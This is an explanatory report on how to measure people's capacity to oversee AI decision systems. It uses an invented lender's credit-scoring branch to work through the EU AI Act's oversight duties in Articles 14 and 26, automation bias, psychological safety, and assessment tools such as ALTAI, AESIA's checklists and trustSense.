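# Measuring how well people in organisations can oversee AI systems

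## What oversight capacity is and why it is measured

Human oversight of AI is the work of people assigned to monitor an AI system in use, judge its outputs and intervene when needed. These people are called overseers. Lenders, hospitals, employers and public authorities use AI systems in decisions that seriously affect other people, and lawmakers have responded to the risk of error partly by requiring human oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act requires it for uses the Act classes as high-risk, including credit scoring. Oversight capacity is how well overseers and their organisation can detect and correct the system's errors, whether or not they have a written procedure for doing so.

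Oversight capacity depends partly on equipment and staffing. It also depends on psychological factors that an assessor cannot learn from an organisation chart: whether people feel safe questioning the AI system, whether they examine its outputs before accepting them, and whether they regard the resulting decision as their own.

In an invented example, a lender uses an AI credit-scoring system. Its branch A has ten staff. Six senior people set policy, including how the branch uses the system, and four junior people, the overseers, review the system's recommendations. For each loan application, the system produces a score and a recommendation to approve or decline. An overseer then either confirms the recommendation or overrides it by disregarding, replacing or reversing it. This review should matter, because a lending case study by HIIG, a Berlin research institute for internet and society,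 found human judgement indispensable in credit decisions, particularly ambiguous ones.

### Arrangement, capacity and performance

An assessor at branch A could measure the oversight arrangement, capacity or performance. The arrangement is the formal setup: a reviewer, an override button and a rule that a reviewer must confirm each decision before it goes out. Capacity is the reviewer's ability to catch an error if one occurs. Performance is whether reviewers actually catch errors.

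Suppose an update makes the system treat missing bank statements as proof of no income, so it recommends declining people who earn a good salary. Branch A's arrangement stays the same. Its capacity depends partly on whether a reviewer can open the payslips, has time to do so, and knows how a missing statement affects a score. Its performance is the share of those wrong recommendations that a reviewer reverses.

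The arrangement is the easiest of the three to check, but it is poor evidence of the other two. EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, reported an experiment in which hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow advice from an AI that had not been programmed for fairness as from one that had. Although this was an experiment and not a working bank, the arrangement was in place throughout and did not filter out the worse advice. EDPS (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor, warned that adding a human to the process does not in itself ensure better outcomes.

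In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, reports that a growing number of studies find people feel more comfortable with an AI system when a human is involved, but that evidence that the human reduces the risk remains limited. A lender could therefore win its customers' confidence with a reviewer who changes nothing. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such set-ups "fictional human oversight" because they weaken human control while keeping up its appearance.

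Measuring performance directly, instead of capacity, is difficult, partly because errors in lending come to light late or never. A bad loan may take years to default, and an applicant whom the lender wrongly declined cannot show that she would have repaid. Errors may also be rare. If the system is wrong in 2% of cases and a reviewer handles 200 files a week, she sees about four errors a week, and nobody knows which files contain them. If reviewers correct nothing for three months, the system may have made no mistakes, or the reviewers may have stopped reading. Assessors can partly solve these problems with a seeded-error test, in which they plant known wrong outputs among the ordinary ones. But a poor result shows only that reviewers missed errors, and the lender needs to know why they missed them to fix the problem.

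A capable overseer has to leave correct outputs alone as well as catch wrong ones. In-Mind's article describes a hypothetical hospital tool that gets 90% of diagnoses right where doctors get 80%. If the doctors overrode the tool every time they disagreed with it, the final decisions would be their own, and accuracy would fall to 80%. A count of overrides does not distinguish overrides of wrong outputs from overrides of correct ones.

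### Four conditions for effective oversight

Much of the later literature on what a reviewer needs in order to have the capacity for oversight starts from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024). They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. A person can reliably reduce a risk only if some available action would avert it, and the person can carry out that action, knows it is needed, and wants to do it. Sterz and colleagues derive four conditions from this, and hold that an overseer is effective if and only if all four are met.

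Causal power here means the ability to make a sufficient difference to the system or its effects. Mere observers lack it, and so do people who have only what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, which seem to change something but do not. A reviewer at the lender has a pseudo-option if they can override a decline but the overnight batch run still sends the applicant the original letter.

Epistemic access means that the overseer understands well enough what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. This knowledge need not be complete. At the lender, the reviewer sees a low score and a recommendation to decline, but nothing on the screen shows that the bank statements are missing.

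Self-control means that the overseer can choose any course of action open to them and follow through on it. Severe lack of sleep can destroy it, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. At the lender, a reviewer who has seen ninety sound recommendations in a row confirms the ninety-first without reading it.

An overseer has fitting intentions for the role if they want to reduce risks while giving due weight to the interests of everyone concerned. A reviewer at the lender lacks such intentions if they notice that a recommendation is wrong but let it stand because the branch ranks its reviewers by files closed per day.

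Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. On this view, the reviewer whose override vanishes overnight is not morally responsible for the decline, even if her name is on the file. They caution against applying this to law, where definitions of responsibility vary. Competence matters in their account because a competent person is more likely to meet the four conditions and keep meeting them, but it is not a condition itself.

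This work is conceptual, and Sterz and colleagues did not test it on overseers. The conditions also depend heavily on the words "sufficient" and "fitting". Knowledge is sufficient when it is enough to achieve the purpose of the oversight, which is nearly circular. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness as deliberate, since a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different levels of control. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree but leave open how much is enough. In its checklist, the data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2026) says that processing likely to result in a high risk to people's rights needs more formalised and robust oversight than low-risk processing, but it does not quantify the difference. An assessor can use the four conditions to decide where to look at branch A, but will have to justify any pass mark separately.

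### Where the psychological dimensions attach

Psychological safety is the shared belief in a team that nobody will punish or humiliate a member for speaking up, asking a question or admitting an error. On the definitions of Sterz and colleagues, it bears mainly on fitting intentions, not causal power. A reviewer who is afraid to press an override button still has a real option, even if an unattractive one, but fear affects whether she will use it. For example, overseers who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand if they think they could not justify overriding it. Fox Rothschild's *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of the supervisor's 2025 paper, puts the two closer together, listing the authority to act "without fear of repercussions" beside the ability to override. Separating them helps because a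 frightened team needs a different repair from a disconnected button, though both can leave wrong declines in place. Fear and lack of power do overlap where a reviewer's only remedy is to persuade a senior colleague.

Critical engagement means examining an AI output against evidence and one's own judgement before accepting or rejecting it. It involves both epistemic access, because a reviewer finds out that a particular file is wrong by examining it, and self-control, because examining takes sustained attention. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output, works against both. Sterz and colleagues point out that this bias is especially likely when a system performs well, because it is then rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. If nothing bad happens for a while, the habit can become what earlier researchers called "learned carelessness".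 A more accurate credit model could therefore make branch A's reviewers less attentive.

Ownership is a person's sense that they are answerable for a decision made with AI and can change it. The sense of being answerable belongs with fitting intentions. The sense of being able to change the decision should follow causal power, and some evidence suggests that it does. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight that involved a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. So a low ownership score at branch A might accurately reflect a bad arrangement. Coaching the reviewers to feel more responsible would then be the wrong remedy, because it would push them towards an outcome that *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) associates with unmet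 conditions, in which people bear responsibility for results they could not effectively influence.

| Condition | Dimensions that bear on it | What those dimensions leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Ownership, in part | Whether an override takes effect; permissions; time left before the decision goes out |
| Epistemic access | Critical engagement | The applicant's documents; explanations of the score; knowledge of credit and of the system's weak points; minutes per file |
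| Self-control | Critical engagement | Workload, fatigue, monotony |
| Fitting intentions | Psychological safety, ownership | Targets and bonuses; conflicts between a reviewer's roles |

Time, tools, information and subject knowledge all fall in the right-hand column. Four reviewers could feel safe, be curious by habit and care a great deal about each decision, and still miss the bank-statement error because the screen does not show which documents the system had. In a joint resolution, privacy regulators made it a separate requirement that overseers have access to everything relevant to the decision (Global Privacy Assembly, 2025). Subject knowledge may also be lacking at branch A. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) observes that the role typically goes to domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, or to people trained to detect AI failures. Branch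 A has given the role to junior staff, who may have neither that expertise nor that training.

### The organisation around the overseer

The psychological dimensions leave out many factors that reviewers don't control. The six senior people decide how many files a reviewer gets in a day, what her screen shows and what happens after an override. Two linked publications address these factors.

*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025) reports on a seminar held in summer 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. The participants' list of human factors covers situation awareness (an up-to-date grasp of what is going on), decision making, cognitive biases, workload, motivation, training and collaboration between overseers. One working group described these as "old human factors wine in a new bottle", and research on automation had indeed dealt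 with most of them long before. Another group made a distinction that is more useful to an assessor. It held that training, interface design and organisational conditions are not themselves oversight, but that oversight cannot be effective without them. A training certificate at branch A is therefore evidence that one requirement for effective oversight is present, but it does not show whether anyone can catch an error.

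The seminar also proposed what to measure, and at which level:

- for the organisation, documentation, costs and overall indicators of success;
- for the overseers, their knowledge of the domain, the AI model and the oversight task, their motivation, efficiency and mental load;
- for the AI system, its performance with and without oversight;
- for the support tools, how easy they are to interpret and how well they help to detect problems.

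These examples come from a workshop, and nobody has validated them as a set. Motivation is the closest of them to the psychological dimensions, and none covers whether a reviewer dares to speak up.

Several of the same people then wrote a fuller framework, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that an organisation has to assign, train for and build into its structure. Oversight is effective, in their account, to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They also break the four conditions into more specific requirements. For monitoring to succeed, overseers must have the relevant information available, notice it and interpret it correctly. For intervention to succeed, they must be able to act, which covers authority, skill, willingness and coordination with others, and the intervention must be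 feasible given its effort, its cost and the time left. Fear and a sense of responsibility would both fall under willingness, which is one item among many.

Gaube and colleagues also split oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, someone corrects individual outputs. In the systemic layer, someone watches how the system behaves over many cases and can have it retrained or redesigned. In the compliance layer, someone enforces legal and contractual duties. In one of their examples, which is similar to the lender example, an AI system scores job applicants from recorded video interviews. Its transcription is worse when the sound is poor, and worse still when the applicant's first language is not English. A hiring manager checks individual applicants, a technician watches error rates and fairness measures across groups, and compliance officers judge whether a reported problem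 is a matter of fairness. When Gaube and colleagues wrote down these roles, they found a risk that two formally designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other.

In branch A, the four junior reviewers are the real-time layer. If the credit system slightly underrates self-employed applicants, each reviewer sees only a few such files a week, each of them arguable, and could not detect the pattern from those files alone, however careful or courageous they were. Someone has to look at the files in aggregate, but nobody does, and an assessor who questions only the four reviewers will never discover this.

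The organisation can also undermine overseers who started out capable. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. They also warn that relying on AI can erode the expertise needed to oversee it, because people practise less and lack feedback. A measurement of capacity therefore goes out of date.

Salgado-Criado (2025), in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, an operations management paper, goes further. He treats oversight as a control function of the organisation, and would decide what that function has to achieve before deciding whether a person, a team, another algorithm or some mixture should carry it out. This is a fair challenge to the assumption that more capable reviewers are always the answer. The privacy regulators also emphasise, in the Global Privacy Assembly resolution, that human oversight is not an adequate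 remedy for a fundamentally flawed system, so even excellent reviewers would not make a bad credit model fit for use.

### Construct, reliability and validity

Nobody can observe psychological safety or critical engagement directly. Psychologists call such qualities constructs. They measure a construct with an instrument, such as a questionnaire, checklist, interview guide or test, and treat the score as evidence about the construct.

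Reliability is how consistently an instrument gives the same result under the same conditions. If the reviewers at branch A fill in a questionnaire on Monday and again a fortnight later, and nothing at the branch has changed, their scores should be close. Two assessors who rate the same interview should also give similar ratings. If scores vary when nothing has changed, a rise after a training course is weak evidence that the course helped. This is a practical concern with only four reviewers, because each one's score makes up a quarter of the result.

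Validity is how far the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of what it is meant to measure. A score can be reliable without being valid. Imagine that the lender asks its four reviewers to agree or disagree with the statement "I check every recommendation carefully before confirming it", and all four agree strongly every month. Their answers are highly consistent, but they may reflect what the reviewers think their managers want to read. To treat the answers as a measure of how carefully reviewers check, an assessor would need evidence from outside the questionnaire, for example that reviewers who agree more strongly also open more documents or catch more planted errors.

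Validity also depends on how a score is used, so it has to be shown for each use. A questionnaire that many hospital teams have answered may support comparisons between hospital teams, but any conclusion about four credit reviewers, and especially about one of them, would need separate evidence.

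## What the EU AI Act asks of overseers and their employers

The lender will want to know whether branch A complies with the law as well as whether its reviewers catch errors. The EU AI Act sets out its main requirements for human oversight in two articles. Article 14 requires the provider to design the AI system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, which here is the software company that sold the credit-scoring system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to suitable people. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, which here is the lender. Both articles apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027.

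Neither article sets a test or a pass mark, so an assessor has to interpret each clause as a set of statements about branch A that evidence could confirm or refute.

### Article 14, clause by clause

Paragraph 4 of the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists five abilities, and the provider must supply the system so that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to exercise them. Strictly, this requirement applies to the system as delivered. If a reviewer doesn't understand the system because she ignored clear instructions, that does not show that the provider broke the rule. But an assessor can hardly find out whether a system enables people to understand it without checking whether its users actually understand it.

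Clause (a) covers understanding the system's capacities and limitations, and monitoring its operation to detect and address anomalies. These are separate abilities, since a reviewer may know that the credit model performs poorly when documents are missing and still not notice that rejections of salaried applicants doubled after last month's update.

Under clause (b), overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The clause applies in particular to systems that give recommendations to people making decisions, as the lender's does. "Remain" implies continuing awareness, so one slide in an induction course two years ago would be weak evidence of it. Even a reviewer who is fully aware of the bias can still show it.

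Clause (c), on interpreting the output correctly, is probably the easiest to test, because there is usually a right answer. For example, if a score of 580 means that one in eight similar applicants defaulted, a test can check whether a reviewer knows this.

Clause (d) requires that overseers can decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A branch rule that allowed overrides only on loans below €10,000 would be hard to reconcile with that wording. It is less clear whether a branch could require a senior colleague to countersign every override, since the reviewer could then start an override but not complete it alone.

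Clause (e) concerns intervening in the system's operation or stopping it, through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Stopping a credit system would mean suspending its recommendations and deciding applications by hand. Letting each junior reviewer do this for the whole lender may not be sensible. The phrase "appropriate and proportionate" arguably allows the lender to give the power to a named senior person, if reviewers can reach that person quickly.

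### Article 26(2) and the evidence for each clause

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers who have the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act does not specify what these are necessary for. The obvious answer is the five abilities in Article 14, so the two articles are best assessed together.

| Clause | What must be true of the person | What must be true of the organisation | Evidence that would show it |
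|---|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a): understand and monitor | The reviewer can name the kinds of application on which the system is unreliable, and notices when its outputs change | The lender gives reviewers the provider's documentation, and someone checks for patterns across all files | Interviews using worked cases; monitoring reports; a record of anomalies that staff reported |
| 14(4)(b): awareness of automation bias | The reviewer can explain how over-reliance might affect her own files | The instructions or the screen warn of it, and the lender repeats the warning | The provider's instructions; dates of reminders; answers to an open question |
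| 14(4)(c): interpret the output | The reviewer reads a score and its explanation correctly | The screen shows the explanation and the documents behind the score | A short test on past files with a known correct reading |
| 14(4)(d): disregard, override or reverse | The reviewer can set aside any recommendation | No rule, permission or overnight process blocks or undoes an override | A trial override, followed through to the applicant's letter |
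| 14(4)(e): intervene or stop | The reviewer knows how to stop the system or whom to call | The lender has a stop procedure, someone on duty who can use it, and a manual process to fall back on | A timed drill |
| 26(2): competence | The reviewer can judge an application without seeing the recommendation | The lender checks this before assigning the role | Files decided without the recommendation, compared with expert decisions |
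| 26(2): training | The reviewer has completed training on this system, including its failures | The lender revises the training when the system changes | Course content and attendance, set against the system's update history |
| 26(2): authority | The reviewer may reverse a recommendation, and knows it | Managers do not forbid or penalise justified overrides | The written mandate; what happened after the last ten overrides; interviews without managers present |
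| 26(2): support | The reviewer has the time, documents and help that each file needs | The lender sets workloads that leave time for review | Minutes per file; access rights; how long queries wait for an answer |

This table is one interpretation and has no official standing. A Spanish agency has published a questionnaire on human oversight, and researchers have discussed how to test compliance empirically. An assessor can establish much of the third column from documents, but must watch or question the reviewers to establish most of the second.

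Under Article 26, deployers must also keep the logs that the system generates, so far as they control them, for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. An assessor who visits once a year might therefore find half of the year's logs gone, unless the lender has agreed to keep them longer or financial services law requires it. Regulated financial institutions fulfil the separate duty to monitor the system's operation by following the internal governance rules of financial services law. This concession does not extend to the choice of overseers under Article 26(2).

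### Who is responsible for automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that Article 14 places the duty in clause (b) on providers, who control only some of the causes of automation bias. Psychological research links the bias to the design of the interface and the information on it, which providers control, but also to tiredness, conscientiousness, training, workload, the complexity of the task, the social environment and whether people have to answer for outcomes. For example, the provider does not decide how many files a reviewer at branch A must clear in an afternoon.

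Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat clause (b) as a duty to notify, which they could meet with a paragraph in the manual. They reject that reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and this would mean little if nobody assessed whether the warnings worked. They also argue that deployers share the duty to the extent that they control the causes of automation bias, so the "necessary" training and support in Article 26(2) must include whatever overseers need to stay aware of it. They call this reading possible and plausible, but no court has had the chance to confirm it because neither article applies yet.

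In practice, deployers may resist. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article by a practitioner who helps deployers prepare for the Act, lists "That is the vendor's job" first among common gaps.

A second criticism is that awareness may be the wrong target. Halving a reviewer's caseload might reduce her over-reliance on the AI system without making her more aware of that tendency. A lender that followed the Act's wording closely could buy an awareness course and leave her workload unchanged. Laux and Ruschemeier want technical standards to refer to current research, and suggest that a standard could include a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified.

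They also note that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names. The Act does not mention algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. Providers may therefore have an incentive to design systems that encourage overseers to reject too much. Those errors would harm both the lender and applicants whose sound approvals a reviewer overturned.

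A breach would also be difficult to prove. One wrong confirmation is rarely enough to show that automation bias was the cause, and re-enacting a review process as an experiment is expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of oversight, such as what overseers were told about the bias and whether the timestamps on their decisions suggest inattention.

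People may also disagree about the right answer. In one of the paper's examples, the provider of a hiring system treats a selection as unfair if one group's success rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the selection fails the provider's test. The employer might still judge it fair, and EU discrimination law has relied less on such statistics than on context. It is then unclear whether an overseer who let the selection stand made an error. This is a reason for branch A to test reviewers first on factual errors, such as the missing bank statements, where nobody disputes the correct answer.

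### The supervisor's paper on mistaken assumptions

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025) covers many of the conditions that a deployer controls. The EDPS states that the paper offers no legal interpretation, so it cannot settle what Article 26(2) means. But it helps show what "support", which the Act leaves undefined, might involve.

The paper discusses assumptions that organisations make about the technology, how people interact with it and how people behave. One is that a system will hand unusual cases to a human. Many systems have no way to detect cases they can't handle, so the application with missing bank statements would reach branch A's reviewer looking like any other decline. Another assumption is that explanations improve oversight. The supervisor cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments, and chose less accurately when an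 incorrect recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. An explanation on the lender's screen is therefore not enough to satisfy an assessor on clause (c).

Organisations also assume that overseers can use the powers they formally hold. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on overrides. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overriding because they feared scrutiny from above.

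In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, an automated system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices. Staff were responsible for checking the notices, and the supervisor considers that in theory they had the power and understanding to override them. Many processed the notices without proper review, under targets that favoured volume over accuracy.

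These cases show how oversight can fail, though the supervisor chose them as illustrations and they give no idea of how often it does. The organisational measures that follow from them are fairly concrete:

- stable contracts, fair pay and healthy working hours;
- enough time for review, adjusted to the kind of decision;
- freedom to override without fear of explicit or implicit consequences;
- training that includes examples of the system's failures and says which type of error matters more;
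- investigation of the whole process after a failure, so that the overseer does not become a scapegoat.

The supervisor cites research that found that exposing people to failures during training can reduce automation bias. Branch A's course could therefore include real examples of wrongly declined applications. It could also tell reviewers how the lender weighs a wrong decline against a wrong approval.

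The supervisor also recommends regular external audits of how much overseers depend on the system. One such audit, of Spain's VioGén system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. This figure alone doesn't show whether officers used independent judgement, since they should mostly agree with a system that is mostly right.

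Another suggestion is to have a second person check important decisions. The two can work in sequence or in parallel. Working in parallel, without seeing each other's decisions, prevents the first judgement from influencing the second. If a senior colleague at branch A saw that a junior reviewer had already confirmed a decline, the second check would not be fully independent, even though both people had signed.

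### Whether the law reaches psychological safety and ownership

Articles 14 and 26 mention only one psychological quality, awareness of automation bias, which is part of critical engagement. It is fairly safe to infer that they also require the rest of critical engagement, because nobody can duly monitor a system or correctly interpret its output without examining it. Neither article mentions psychological safety or ownership.

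The argument for reading freedom from fear and a sense of ownership into the Act is that authority and support have little effect without them. Poland's advisers had authority, but some had managers who forbade them to use it. Suppose that branch A forbids nothing, but the last reviewer who overrode a recommendation had to defend herself in front of all six senior staff. Her colleagues still have the same authority on paper, but they will probably not use it. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, and they cannot do so if they are afraid to use their authority. Laux and Ruschemeier reason in the same way about awareness, though they do not extend the point to fear. A similar argument applies to ownership, because a reviewer who thinks of the decision as the machine's has little reason to use the authority and time that the lender gives her.

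One objection is that this interpretation goes beyond the text of the law. Lawmakers listed four things in Article 26(2) and could have added a fifth. An employer can give someone authority but can only influence whether they feel confident enough to use it. Article 26(3) also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and activities when they implement the provider's oversight measures.

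The reply seems right about the wording, even if the argument is right about what makes oversight work. The disagreement matters less to an assessor, because managers who punish overrides are in practice withdrawing the authority they granted on paper, and that is evidence under Article 26(2) itself. A low score for psychological safety is a good reason to look for such conduct, though it is not a breach.

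Ownership has a weaker basis in the Act. The authority required by Article 26(2) covers the power to change a decision, but the article doesn't require a reviewer to feel answerable for it. A lender that cited high ownership scores as proof of compliance might be preparing to blame its reviewers, which the supervisor warns against. An assessment report should therefore separate its legal findings from its psychological ones.

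### Related duties

Article 4 of the Act, on AI literacy, has applied since 2 February 2025. It originally required organisations that provide or use AI systems to do their best to make their staff sufficiently AI-literate. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act, replaced that wording from 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI systems for them, taking account of those people's knowledge, experience and training, the context of use, and the people affected. Providers and deployers do not have to guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual.

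A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls this an obligation of means, meaning that the lender must make an effort but need not achieve a result. A poor score on a literacy test at branch A would not in itself show a breach of Article 4, but having taken no measures would. The change does not weaken Article 26(2), which still requires overseers of high-risk systems to have the necessary competence.

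The European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers*, in a version that predates the amendment, warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions might be ineffective and insufficient. Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a think-tank proposal, goes much further for overseers of high-risk systems, recommending a documented competence assessment with a review at least once a year or whenever the system changes. Interface advises against certificates for now, because nobody has yet validated a suitable measure and certification could become a box-ticking exercise.

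Article 27 requires some deployers, including those that use AI to evaluate creditworthiness, to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe how the deployer implements human oversight measures. Under the 2026 amendments, a lender may refer to or reuse relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment, and the EU's AI Office must develop a template questionnaire. An assessor of oversight can use the description mainly as a list of claims to check. If a lender states that reviewers examine every declined application, the assessor can check whether the timestamps are consistent with that.

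Separately from the AI Act, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. A decision falls outside that rule only if human involvement is meaningful, but Laux and Ruschemeier note that the level required remains unclear. They cite a 2023 ruling about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. By their account, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the final loan decision was decisively based on the automated one, even if the person responsible had real power to decide. They conclude that an organisation could comply with Articles 14(4)(b) and 26(2) of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

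Branch A faces this question now, before the AI Act's oversight rules apply. Showing that reviewers can override a recommendation would not settle it, because the court looked at what actually determined the outcome. The rule may also change. Proposals to amend the GDPR were still under negotiation when the amended AI Act entered into force, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

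### Dates and standards

Articles 14, 26 and 27 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the EU safety legislation listed in Annex I.

For a system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only if its design changes significantly after that date. The lender's system might therefore fall outside them in 2028, so an assessor should ask when it first went into service and what has changed since. Whether an update to the handling of missing bank statements counts as a significant change is a question for a lawyer. For systems intended for use by public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed significantly.

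The European standard on human oversight is late. In 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies to draft harmonised standards, which would give providers technical specifications for meeting the Act's requirements. Laux and Ruschemeier reported in 2025 that nothing had yet appeared on how to make overseers aware of automation bias. In July 2026 lawmakers still gave the delay in standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules, and they instructed the Commission to have supporting measures in place in time. The Commission had proposed tying the start of the rules to the readiness of such support, but the final text, as A&O Shearman explains, sets fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin even if the standard is still missing.

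## How existing instruments assess oversight

Until the European standard on oversight is available, organisations have to choose among instruments that public bodies, researchers and companies wrote for their own purposes. Most of the established ones assess the AI system. In *trustSense*, Kioskli, Fotis and colleagues (2025) list seventeen tools for assessing or managing trustworthy AI, from a risk framework by NIST, the US standards institute, to IBM's software for detecting bias. They find that most of these tools examine systems or processes and leave out how well an organisation's people can oversee AI. They were presenting a tool to fill this gap, so they had a reason to look for it. The list also includes questionnaires from the University of Basel that measure how far users trust an AI system. Trust differs from oversight capacity, and a reviewer at branch A who trusted the credit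 system completely might oversee it poorly.

### Checklists

The European Commission published its Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) in 2020. Organisations use it to assess themselves against seven requirements, including human agency and oversight. The questions under that heading include whether overseers have had specific training and whether someone can safely abort an operation. ALTAI is free, and the Belgian initiative AI4Belgium runs an online version that shows an organisation's strengths and gaps. The list is four years older than the AI Act, so its questions do not follow Article 14 clause by clause.

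A bigger problem for branch A is who fills in the list. According to FFG's *Evaluation of human oversight for AI and development of an assessment tool* (2025), a project description from Austria's research funding agency, developers had to complete the list's 2019 predecessor themselves. The software company can truthfully answer that its credit system has an override function, but it cannot know that branch A gives a reviewer four minutes per file, or how managers treated the last person who overrode a recommendation.

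Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, stays much closer to the law. Its guide for providers and deployers (AESIA, 2025) goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph and suggests measures for each. The guide is not binding, and AESIA wrote it before the 2026 amendments to the Act. A set of self-assessment spreadsheets accompanies it, one for each of twelve requirements, including human oversight. According to AESIA's *Manual de checklist de guías de requisitos*, organisations use them to diagnose their own compliance, obtain indicators of their progress, and plan the remaining work. Mondaq's *AESIA's Guides to Support Compliance with the European Artificial Intelligence Act* describes the tool as an Excel file with nine tabs. AESIA publishes the files on its website.

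The spreadsheets score progress in putting measures in place, and the guide is mostly about documents. It lists 32 documents that can help demonstrate compliance, none of which records how well an overseer performed. Twenty are for the provider, eleven are for the deployer, and one, on biometric identification, is for both. Eight of the deployer's eleven state what the AI system has to support under other articles of the Act, such as those on data and cybersecurity. The other three describe the deployer's governance model, the system's level of autonomy and the accompanying procedure.

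Yet the guide suggests a measure that would produce such a record. For the clause on automation bias, AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode, which is a seeded-error test built into the system. In one of AESIA's examples, a system that recommends public aid proposes an amount that does not fit a family's income and needs. The official has to notice this, mark it as an error and enter the right range. The lender could do the same by having the system recommend declining a salaried applicant whose payslips are on file. AESIA would allow the mode only in test environments, because in live use it might cause a real mistake. The provider has to describe the mode in its manuals, but the list of documents does not include the results. A lender could therefore hold every document on the list without knowing whether any reviewer had spotted an error.

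*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes this as a general dilemma between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and empirical tests, which take a lot of resources because people oversee AI in so many different settings. A checklist is a reasonable way to find out whether a document exists. It needs evidence of validity only when someone takes the result to mean that overseers can do their job, and AESIA's guide offers no such evidence.

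### What trustSense asks and how it scores

trustSense is a questionnaire about people, which its makers describe as a measure of "human oversight maturity". It belongs to trustilio, a company in Amsterdam that employs all five of the researchers who wrote the 2025 paper about it. The EU's research programme funded the work through a project called FAITH. An earlier paper by three of them, Fotis, Kioskli and Seralidou (2025), in *Charting Trustworthiness*, prints 24 items.

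There are four groups of respondents, each with its own questionnaire:

- AI technical teams, who develop and test the system;
- domain AI users, who apply its outputs in decisions, such as clinicians and financial analysts;
- cybersecurity defenders, who protect it from attack;
- cybersecurity investigators, who rate the skill and resources of a real or simulated attacker.

Branch A's reviewers would be domain AI users. The investigators' questionnaire is about adversaries and does not measure how well anyone oversees a credit decision.

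The other three questionnaires share twelve trait dimensions. Four concern standards: responsibility and ethics, integrity, adherence to policy, and privacy. Five concern how the team deals with threats and change: awareness of threats, problem-solving, adaptability, resilience, and openness to interventions. The remaining three are collaboration, motivation, and access to resources. A further block on technical proficiency varies with the role. For domain users, it covers interpreting outputs critically and recognising bias, which is the closest trustSense comes to assessing critical engagement. No dimension covers whether people dare to question the AI system or a colleague, since "openness to interventions" means accepting feedback from outside. "Responsibility and ethics" concerns the team's collective adherence to principles, so it would not measure whether a reviewer feels responsible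 for a particular decline.

Respondents rate statements about their team from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some of the 24 published statements are relevant to Article 14. One is that the team knows the intended use, normal operation and expected outcomes of its AI systems, which resembles part of clause (a). Others are hard to answer. One is that the team keeps a compliance score above 95% in regular audits, which is a matter of record, and a team that has never been audited has no obvious answer. Another is that technological failures do not reduce the team's performance. As printed, its score is reversed, so a resilient team that agreed with it would lose points. These items belong to the version for technical teams. Neither paper prints the proficiency items for domain users, which are the most relevant to branch A. Kioskli and colleagues summarise the Act's requirements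 for oversight but do not match items to its clauses.

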